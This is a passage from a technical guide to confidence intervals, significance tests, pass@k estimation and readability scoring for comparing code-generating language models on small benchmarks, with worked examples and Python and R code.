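Arawjo chose Bonett–Price for its better worst-case coverage, lower false positive rate (1.2% against 2.3% for the Bayesian method) and speed. The first two reasons are weaker than they look. He used only 300 data sets per scenario for paired intervals, so a coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The lowest of many such figures also tends to be too low by chance. The difference between worst cases of 91.7% and 89.0% is therefore poor evidence that one method is safer. Both false positive rates are far below 5%, and the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24% against 20%).

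A better argument against the Bayesian method is that, as Arawjo reports, it deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The likely cause is how Bowyer and colleagues calculate the interval. They draw 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior, then weight each by how well it fits the data. With more data, fewer combinations fit well, so the interval depends on only a few draws. If that is the cause, more draws or a better sampling method would fix it.

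With 30 functions, then, the two methods perform about equally well. Bonett–Price is easier to calculate, which makes it the more convenient default.

The modified May–Johnson interval, another adjustment of the normal-approximation formula, was the narrowest of those with good average coverage, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst scenario.

### Tests do better than intervals

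The normal approximation causes less trouble in significance tests. In Arawjo's synthetic data, when two models were equally good and there were 30 items, a paired t-test gave a false positive 2.6% of the time, McNemar's mid-p test 1.5% and the exact version 0.7%. Averaged over all sample sizes, the three tests detected real differences between models 37%, 33% and 28% of the time. Those real differences were 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, which is about 9 or 18 percentage points for pass rates near 70%.

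A test can only give a false positive when the models are equally good, so its false positive rate depends only on how the method behaves in that case. The discordant functions then tend to split evenly, which suits the normal approximation. An interval also has to be right when one model is much better and nearly all the discordant functions favour it. Bowyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fixed the true rates. The paired normal-approximation interval covered about as well as the Bayesian one for equally good models, but did worse as the gap between the models grew.

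A zero-width interval can count as a success in a simulation. If two equally good models pass and fail the same functions in a set of 30, the interval for the difference in their scores runs from zero to zero and contains the true difference. The same interval misses the true difference if one model is really 5 points better.

For McNemar's mid-p test, the false positive rate reached 7.7% in the worst synthetic scenario and 8.7% in the worst real one. Chance alone could produce rates this high across many scenarios with 300 data sets each. In Fagerland and colleagues' exact calculations, which have no simulation error, the rate never exceeded 4.95%.

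### The bootstrap

To bootstrap a pass rate on 30 functions, a computer draws 30 results at random from the 30 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some functions appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the new set's pass rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95% percentile bootstrap interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these rates. To compare two models, the computer draws functions and keeps both models' results on each function together.

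For the smaller model in the running example, with 18 passes, the bootstrap interval runs from 43.3% to 76.7%, and the Wald interval runs from 42.5% to 77.5%. They are similar because resampling 30 results with 60% passes is the same as tossing a coin 30 times with a 60% chance of a pass each time. The spread therefore depends on the observed rate, as in the Wald formula, and the bootstrap has the same weakness. If a model passes all 30 functions, every resample contains only passes, and the interval is again 100% to 100%. Taking more resamples doesn't help, because the original data contain no failures to draw. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval and still found coverage too low.

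Evaluation software differs on whether to use the bootstrap. Chandrahas's evalci offers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for one model's pass rate, but uses a bootstrap interval for the difference in paired comparisons. Arawjo "strongly" advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. His evidence is convincing for 30 functions, where the percentile bootstrap interval covered the true difference 91% of the time even on real data. The BCa version, which is meant to correct for bias and skew, covered it only 88% of the time.

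His warning is less persuasive near 100 items. He writes that no bootstrap interval reached nominal coverage on paired pass/fail data even at that size. The percentile bootstrap did fall short on his synthetic data, with 88.6% coverage, but those data include very lopsided pairs, such as one model passing 52% of the items and the other passing none. On real benchmark data, the same method had 95.5% coverage.

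In one demonstration, Arawjo wrote eight prompts asking a one-billion-parameter model to classify support tickets and ran them on 120 tickets. He then repeatedly drew samples of 20 tickets and treated each sample as the whole test. The highest-scoring prompt in a sample was suboptimal 43% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts contained the difference measured on the full 120 tickets 88% of the time, and BCa intervals did so 82% of the time.

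Bonett–Price intervals, widened to allow for all 28 comparisons, were almost never wrong, but they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, they ruled it out in 97%. That 97% is probably too high for a new test of 80 tickets, because each draw contained two thirds of the 120 tickets whose results were treated as the truth.

Engineers at Indeed defend the bootstrap in *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026). They simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% on 100, 200 and 400 inputs. With one answer per input, bootstrap coverage was between 95.2% and 96.0%. This result is compatible with Arawjo's because the engineers tested no set smaller than 100 inputs and no accuracy near 0% or 100%. At 70% accuracy, even the Wald interval has the right coverage with 30 items.

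Their main argument is that one procedure works for almost any measure, including average cost, response time and statistics with no convenient formula. That is a good reason to use it for such measures on larger sets. The argument doesn't apply to a pass rate, which has a convenient formula. For small sets where no formula exists, Anglin proposes adding one or two imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures to the data before resampling. Her adjustment follows Agresti and Coull's reasoning and keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point after a perfect score.

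### What the designs favour and what they miss

The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues was bound to favour their Bayesian intervals, because they drew the true pass rates from a uniform distribution and then used a uniform prior. When the prior matches the distribution the true values were drawn from, a 95% credible interval must contain the true value 95% of the time on average, for any sample size. The same applies to their paired simulation, where the prior on the correlation also matched. These results confirm that the software works and show how badly the other methods do, but they can't show that the Bayesian interval suits real models.

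Their additional experiments are a fairer test because they include true rates that don't match the prior. In one, the true rates clustered around 83%, but the analysis used a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary on small sets, but this problem faded quickly as the sets grew. In these and other mismatched cases, their coverage was generally at least as high as the normal approximation's. Arawjo's fixed rates and real data were also unrelated to the prior, and the Bayesian interval for a single model did well on them on average.

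Coverage can still be much lower in some scenarios than on average. In Arawjo's worst synthetic scenario, the Bayesian interval for one pass rate contained the true rate 81% of the time. Coverage can fall this low when, for example, a model with a true rate of 98% is tested on ten functions. One failure gives an interval that ends at 97.7%, below the true rate. The interval therefore contains 98% only when the model passes all ten, which happens 82% of the time.

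The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 90.8%, but that figure is partly luck, because Arawjo tested no rates above 98%, and with 30 functions the interval's coverage drops most sharply just above 99.4%. In the same simulations, the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%.

All these studies also assume that the items are a random sample. The synthetic data sets satisfy this by construction. The real-data experiments draw items at random from a large benchmark, so they show how well 30 random items estimate the score on that benchmark, but not how well 30 hand-written functions represent the code a team needs. Arawjo's real benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and reading, and none of them tests code generation. The arithmetic of passes and failures is the same for code, but the spread of pass rates and the agreement between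 models may differ.

### The case for normal-theory error bars

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations generally. He argues that the central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance, provided there is "a large number of questions". Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. One short formula then works for pass/fail results, fractional scores and paired differences, and a variant handles related questions. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

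Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation usually works when its assumptions hold. But they deliberately name no exact threshold for how many questions are enough, because the number depends on the case and can't be known in advance. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use, no worse on large sets and much better on small ones. Their slowest Bayesian method took 200 milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle.

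For pass rates on a few dozen functions, the reply is right, but the practical difference shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. If a model passes 137 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the Wald interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%. That 0.8-point difference at each end is too small to affect the choice of model. With the 1,000 questions that Miller suggests, the two methods give practically identical intervals unless nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

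The normal approximation also works better for numeric scores than for pass/fail results. In Arawjo's simulations with 30 items, t-intervals for the paired difference between two models contained the true difference 95.0% of the time for continuous scores and 94.8% of the time for ratings from 1 to 5. Differences between numeric scores can take many values, so they are rarely all equal and the estimated standard error is rarely zero.

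## Repeated generations and related functions

So far, each model in the example has written one answer per function. Language models normally choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. A second run on the same 30 functions would therefore give somewhat different results, and many researchers generate several answers per function to average out this variation. The extra answers are useful, but they add less information than the same number of answers to new functions would, because they all concern the same 30 functions.

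### Two sources of variation

Suppose the smaller model writes ten answers to each function and 180 of the 300 pass, which is again 60%. In this invented data, the passes fall as follows:

| Passes out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The model always solves 13 functions and never solves seven. On the other ten, the result depends on the generation.

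Write pᵢ for the model's pass probability on function i and p for the average over functions. The variance of a single pass/fail result then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part, the between-function variance, reflects how much the functions differ in difficulty for this model. The second, the between-generation variance, reflects luck on individual answers. Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise. In the example, the variance of 0.24 splits into 0.18 between functions and 0.06 between generations.

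Estimating the two parts requires a correction, because the observed shares of passes vary more than the true probabilities do. With K generations per function, the between-generation variance is the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) times K/(K − 1). The between-function variance is the variance of the observed shares minus 1/K of the between-generation variance. The correction matters most when comparing models. In a test with five generations per question, Wang found that omitting it made the between-question variance of the difference wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

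The intraclass correlation is the between-function share of the total variance. Here it is 0.18/0.24, or 0.75.

### Why 300 answers count as about 39

If n functions each get K generations and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the variance of the pass rate is

Var(pᵢ)/n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nK) = p(1 − p)/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the true variance to the variance of nK independent results. In the example it is 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75, so the 300 answers are equivalent to 300/7.75, or about 39, independent observations.

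The Wilson interval for 180 passes out of 300 is 54.4% to 65.4%. With the effective sample size of 39, it widens to 44.4% to 73.8%. One generation per function gave 42.3% to 75.4%, so ten times as much computing narrowed the interval by less than 4 points.

Miller warns against pooling all the answers in this way, but *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard error that divides by the total number of answers, which would be 2.8 points here. Later, the paper gives the correct variance formula, which leads to a standard error of 7.9 points.

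However many generations the model writes, the effective sample size can't exceed n/ρ. The table shows it for 30 functions.

| Intraclass correlation | 1 generation | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 46 | 68 | 81 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Measured intraclass correlations cover much of this range. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps, mostly with 64 attempts per question. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of questions correctly. For code, Wang's online table *model CRUXEval output T0.8* gives the two kinds of noise for models that predict what short Python functions will output. The correlation calculated from its figures is about 0.72 for Magicoder,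 a seven-billion-parameter model, at a temperature of 0.8, so 0.75 is a realistic value for a small model.

### What extra generations can and cannot reduce

Extra generations shrink only the between-generation part of the variance. In the example, the standard error for generalized accuracy falls from 8.9 points with one generation to 7.9 with ten, and it would never fall below 7.8. With 300 answers in total, testing 300 functions once each would give a standard error of 2.8 points. Adding functions is therefore more useful than adding generations, as Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude, provided more functions are available.

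Benchmark accuracy is the pass rate on these 30 functions alone. Its only source of error is randomness in the generations, so repeating them cuts the standard error from 4.4 points to 1.4. The 300 answers therefore estimate the model's score on this benchmark quite precisely, but they only slightly improve the estimate of how it would do on other functions.

Extra generations help more when comparing two models, because pairing already cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If the larger model also has an intraclass correlation of 0.75, ten generations from each model would reduce the standard error of the difference from 9.5 points to about 7.7. The reduction is often larger for real pairs of models. Wang found that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise in paired differences, though not necessarily in single scores. On HumanEval, he estimates that averaging over many generations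 lowers the difference needed for p < 0.05 from 8 points to between 2 and 4. By the same arithmetic, the threshold on 30 functions would fall from 18 points to between 5 and 9.

McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail from each model on each function, so it doesn't work with results averaged over repeated generations. The usual alternative is to subtract one model's pass rate from the other's on each function and calculate a t-interval from the 30 differences.

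### Estimating pass@k

With several generations, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. This measure suits settings where a user can run the tests and keep whichever answer works. For a function with c passes among K generations, Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k),

which they average over all functions. It is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one pass. Take a function with two passes in ten, and let k be 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no pass, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

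The obvious alternative, 1 − (1 − c/K)ᵏ, gives 0.672. Chen and colleagues showed that it is too low on average, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when K exceeds 5k. A model can therefore appear to improve just because someone generated more answers. Over all 30 functions in the example, pass@5 is 72.3% by the unbiased estimator and 70.9% by the alternative. Putting the overall pass rate into the alternative formula is a worse mistake, because it ignores the seven functions that the model never solved and gives 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%.

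A Wilson interval doesn't apply directly to the 72.3%, because its formula is for a count of passes among independent trials. Here each function contributes a fraction such as 0.778, and the 300 answers aren't independent. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical Bayesian model and say they don't see how best to construct a non-Bayesian interval, but a t-interval is a simple option. If the functions are a random sample, their 30 estimates are independent and the standard error of their average is 7.8 points, so the t-interval runs from 56% to 88%. Like the Wald interval, it has the weakness of shrinking to a point if every function scores 1.

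The Wilson interval is still valid when k equals the number of generations, because each function's estimate is then either 0 or 1. The smaller model solved 23 functions at least once in ten tries, so its pass@10 is 77%, with an interval from 59% to 88%.

```python
import numpy as np
from math import comb

c = np.repeat([10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0],     # passes out of K
              [13, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 7])     # functions with that count
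n, K = len(c), 10
share = c / K

within = np.mean(share * (1 - share)) * K / (K - 1)   # 0.059
between = np.var(share) - within / K                  # 0.181
rho = between / (between + within)                    # 0.75
n * K / (1 + (K - 1) * rho)                           # about 39

def pass_at(k):
    est = np.array([1 - comb(K - x, k) / comb(K, k) for x in c])
    return est.mean(), est.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)

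pass_at(5)                                            # 0.723, 0.078
```

### Pooling information across functions

The unbiased estimator needs at least k generations per function, so it can't estimate pass@50 from ten generations. Several recent methods avoid this limit by estimating how pass probabilities are distributed over functions. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution and fit its two parameters, α and β, to the counts of passes. Pass@k is then the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution, where p is a function's pass probability. They also allocate more of the generations to the hardest functions, which largely determine pass@k when k is large.

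For the example, a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 0.133 matches both the mean of 60% and the intraclass correlation of 0.75. It gives a pass@5 of 72.1%, close to the direct estimate, and a pass@50 of 83%. The pass@50 estimate depends on the seven functions the model never solved, because a beta distribution assumes that every function has some chance of success. If the model can't solve those seven at all, pass@50 can't exceed 77%, and ten generations per function are too few to tell whether it can. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues examine this problem on three coding benchmarks, including HumanEval, and find that adding an explicit group of functions with zero chance of success can help.

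Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They tested it on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded attempts each. From five attempts per question, they predicted the average of two measures: the probability that all of 60 attempts succeed and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60. The average error was 4.8 points on one collection of 30-task sets, compared with 12.9 for the simple plug-in calculation, and 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7. The unbiased estimator was more accurate when there were at least k attempts per task, so they recommend pooling only for larger k and for intervals.

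Pooling doesn't make up for having few tasks. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models, but this is a lenient test because the intervals allow for chance in the selection of tasks, and the 80-attempt result came from the same 30 tasks. Both methods also assume that attempts on a task are independent, so neither applies to an agent that reads the error messages from its last attempt before trying again.

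### Functions made from one template

Functions can be related in the same way as generations. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 templates for *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* and filled each with different values. In one, the task is to sum the even integers between two positions in a list, and the positions change from one variant to the next. The 22 models they tested solved all the variants of some templates, none of others, and only some of the variants of many. A model's results on variants of one template are therefore correlated but not always identical.

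Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller's version adds up, within each template, the products of the deviations of every pair of functions from the overall average, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. For pass/fail results this simplifies to

SE = √(sum over templates of (passes − expected passes)²) / n,

where the expected passes are the template's number of functions times the overall pass rate. Suppose the 30 functions came from six templates with five variants each, and the smaller model passed 5, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them. The expected number is 3 per template, so the squared deviations add up to 22 and the standard error is √22/30, or 15.6 points instead of 8.9. The 30 functions are worth about ten independent ones. For a comparison of two models, the same calculation uses the difference between their results on each function.

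Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by 10% on one real reading benchmark and tripled it on another. If each function also has several generations, clustering by template accounts for both the repeated generations and the related functions.

The method works poorly with few clusters, because it estimates the variation between templates from the templates themselves. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports that the usual clustered tests give far too many false positives when either the treated or the untreated group has few clusters. Jackknife versions, which repeat the calculation with one cluster left out each time, do better. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that the wild cluster bootstrap, a popular alternative for few clusters, seems to need rather restrictive assumptions about how alike the clusters are.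 *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (2014) found that the formula worked well with many small clusters and low correlation within them, but gave too many false positives when that correlation was high. These studies concern economic data and regression, but six templates would count as few in any of them.

A cautious alternative is to treat the six template averages as the data. With five degrees of freedom, the t-multiplier is 2.571 rather than 1.96, and the interval runs from 16% to above 100%. The clustered formula with 1.96 gives 29% to 91%, which is narrower only because it does not account for how poorly six numbers determine a standard error.

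### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the different kinds of variation together. For model m and function i, one version is

log(pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ)) = aₘ + uᵢ + vᵢₘ,

where aₘ is the model's overall ability, uᵢ is how easy the function is for all models, and vᵢₘ is how much easier it is for this model in particular. The abilities are fixed unknown numbers. The other two terms are random draws from normal distributions, whose spread the software estimates. In R, the lme4 package fits it in one line:

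```r
glmer(pass ~ model + (1 | fn) + (1 | fn:model), family = binomial, data = results)
```

Estimating the last term requires several generations per function. With only one, luck on a single answer is indistinguishable from a model's particular strength on that function.

In their NIST report, Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with statistical models of this family. They tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models answering three large benchmarks of questions and reasoning tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all the methods gave similar estimates, but the intervals were widest when calculated from the simple average, narrower with several trials per question, and narrowest with the mixed model.

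The statistical model also separates inconsistency across repeated answers from differences in question difficulty. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the table questions were more consistent across attempts, but those questions varied more in difficulty. Repeated generations would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the argument task.

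Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. With 30 functions and two language models, it is hard to check whether difficulty follows a normal distribution, and the estimate of its spread will be rough. A mixed model is more attractive when a team has tested many language models on the same functions.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, can also vary between evaluations. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models that included the scaffold to 22 agent benchmarks, several of them with only 33 to 65 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was at least 0.94 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models across different scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised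 these lower values by at most 0.10. Reliability also rises when a leaderboard includes both very strong and very weak systems, so the high values don't mean that 33 tasks can separate two similar small models.

### How much scores change between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which require fixes to real software projects. They used three models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters, and two scaffolds. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, it would be roughly 3 to 7 points on 30 tasks, a range that includes the 4.4 points in the running example.

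One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five. *AgentLens* (2026) found similar instability on a test set about the size of the running example. Over five identical runs, a mid-range model always passed 15 of the 32 cases, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, in the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The standard formula gives these numbers if the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, so they apply to gains on those same 500 tasks. Wang criticises error bars based only on repeated runs because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

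He also shows that the standard deviation of total scores from a few runs is a poor measure of run-to-run variation. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, calculating the variance from the results on each question was about 500 times more efficient.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to combine repeated answers, and its credible intervals can guide how many more to generate. It advises saying that two models differ only if their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly.

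### One run at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token with the highest computed score, a method called greedy decoding. In principle, this gives the same answer every time, so one run would be enough.

In practice, greedy output can change with the hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on how many requests the machine processes together. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of the small model Qwen3-8B in which the answer to a fixed prompt changed at the 58th token when the machine processed eight copies at once, but not with 32 or 128 copies.

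In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much the greedy scores of four models with seven or eight billion parameters varied across 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 2.3 points on a set of easy coding problems. On 30 mathematics problems, it was under 2 points for two ordinary models, but 4.6 and 9.2 for two models that write long chains of reasoning. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was at most 0.4 points on either set. Agents can magnify such differences over many steps. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, agents' scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual temperature.

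Even perfectly repeatable output wouldn't make the score more informative about other functions. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets a question right if that chance is above one half and wrong if it is below. This removes the randomness within each answer but triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single random answer. Wang's measurements show a smaller shift. For one 33-billion-parameter coding model, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the prediction noise from 0.88 points to 0.49 and raised the data noise from 1.5 to 1.7, while the total stayed at 1.8, according to *model CRUXEval output T0.2* and its companion table.

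Temperature can also change the score itself. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, but Honarvar and colleagues found little or no effect on accuracy for most models. A score from greedy decoding may therefore not predict how well a model will perform at another temperature.

One greedy run shows how many of the 30 functions the model solves with its most likely answers on a particular machine. Each function has one pass-or-fail result, so the Wilson interval and McNemar's test both apply. A single run can't show how consistent the model is or be used to estimate pass@k. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single greedy run, and several runs at a non-zero temperature, with error bars, for anyone who has enough computing power.

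## Readability scores

Readability scores are meant to measure how easily a person can read, check and change code, while a pass rate shows only whether the code works. Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, define readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". By that definition, any automatic score is a prediction of how easy people would find the code to understand.

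### Four kinds of score

Formulas calculate a number from features that a program can count. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points (each `if`, `for` or `while`) plus one, so a lower value means simpler code. Halstead volume is N × log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands in the code and n is the number of distinct ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give the standard maintainability index, which combines the two with length:

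171 − 5.2 × ln(V) − 0.23 × C − 16.2 × ln(S).

Here V is the Halstead volume, C is the cyclomatic complexity and S is the number of logical lines. A higher index is supposed to mean more maintainable code, but it mostly reflects length. Doubling both the volume and the number of lines lowers the index by 14.8 points, while adding a decision point without changing either lowers it by 0.23. Xu and colleagues also sort variable and function names into types, such as single letters or words joined by underscores.

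Other tools learn from human ratings. Buse and Weimer had 120 students rate 100 short pieces of Java code from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). They trained a classifier on features such as line length and the number of names to tell readable snippets from unreadable ones. It matched the students' average verdict about 80% of the time.

In *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability* (2017), Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues added features based on wording, such as how many of the words in names appear in a dictionary and how much vocabulary the comments and code share. Their tool scores code from 0 (surely unreadable) to 1 (surely readable), according to *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025). The released version handles only Java, so it can't score Python benchmarks such as HumanEval.

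Researchers can also ask people to rate readability directly, usually on the same 1-to-5 scale or with a yes-or-no question. An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output, can use any scale the prompt specifies. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten judges, six of them with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on 656 snippets that people had already rated. Prompts that listed criteria developers care about, including nesting, length and a clear purpose, brought the judges' scores closer to people's on test code but also made the scores more variable.

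### How well the scores agree with people

People often disagree about how readable code is. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.23 for nine students who rated 124 Java methods. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.14 for 390 programmers who judged Java code written by a language model.

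Raters disagree partly because their tastes differ and partly because they are inconsistent. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025), Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues show a snippet that some raters gave a 5 and others a 1. They also found that about 32% of the ratings in one data set and 23% in another might contradict other ratings by the same person. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports much better agreement, 0.78, among developers with similar backgrounds, though this figure may not be directly comparable with alpha. A team choosing a model for its own use may therefore get more consistent ratings from its own developers than from a mixed panel.

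Averaging several raters' scores reduces the noise. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, the reliability of the average of m raters' scores is m × r/(1 + (m − 1) × r). When r is 0.23, the reliability is 0.37 for two raters and 0.73 for nine.

In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) compared automatic methods on six data sets with 1,100 human-rated pieces of code. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a method orders the code exactly as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

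| Method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statements and declarations | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| Posnett's formula (Halstead volume, entropy, lines) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Tool of Scalabrino and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Wang and Barr's own method | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

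The number of statements has a negative correlation because people tend to find longer code less readable. Wang and Barr's method is a linear regression on 11 features, including how poorly a small language model predicts the names and constants in the code. They chose the features using all six data sets, which may make the result look a little better than it is.

Some of the other figures are also too favourable. Scalabrino and colleagues' tool had correlations of 0.59 to 0.69 on the three data sets used to develop it, but 0.33 to 0.41 on the other three. Sergeyuk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.325 between the tool's yes-or-no classifications of the AI-written Java and the majority view. Three other predictors, including Posnett's formula, had correlations close to zero. Posnett's formula classified 118 of the 120 snippets as readable, so it hardly distinguished between them.

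GPT-6.1 Sol's highest correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 17 programs. The judge is good at detecting obvious damage. When Wang and Barr deliberately made code less readable, for example by garbling names or inserting unrelated lines, the judge gave lower scores to 95.5% of the Java versions and 92.7% of the Python ones. But it also gave 18 out of 20 to a dense snippet that people had rated 2.6 out of 5 on average. Judges are less reliable when differences are subtle, as they probably are between two competent models' solutions to the same function.

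He and colleagues also show that a common way of validating judges makes them look too good. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of several human ratings, but compare people only with each other. A median is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. This made the judge Mistral Large seem better than people, with an alpha of 0.28 against 0.23. Comparing each person with the median of the other raters raised the human figure to 0.40. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) reached only 0.17 to 0.19. Two systems that combine several LLM judgements reached 0.46 and 0.52, not significantly different from the human figure.

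Even an accurate overall readability score doesn't show why code is easy or hard to read. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that code from language models was about as readable overall as human-written code, but had different readability problems.

### Intervals and tests for scores

The Wilson interval can be calculated from just the number of passes and the total number of functions, because the pass rate determines the variance of the individual results. If a model passes 60% of functions, their standard deviation is 0.49. Readability scores that average 3.6 on a 1-to-5 scale can have a standard deviation anywhere from almost zero to 1.9, so researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the individual scores. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and using the Wilson formula would usually give an interval that is much too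 wide, because the formula uses the variance the scores would have if every one were a 1 or a 5.

In the running example, both models pass the same 16 functions. Suppose two people rate both models' code for these functions from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote which, and average their ratings. The larger model's score minus the smaller model's is as follows:

| Difference in points | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
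|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The mean difference is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is 0.9. A t-interval for the mean paired difference is

mean ± t × SD/√n.

For 16 functions, t is 2.131, and the standard error is 0.9/√16 = 0.225. The half-width is therefore 0.48, and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points. The larger model's code might be almost a point more readable or no more readable. If the true difference is 0.4, detecting it with 80% power would take about 40 functions that both models pass.

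The t-interval accounts only for the chance involved in which functions were included. If both raters happen to like the larger model's commenting style, all 16 differences shift together, and adding functions won't correct that, though adding raters would help.

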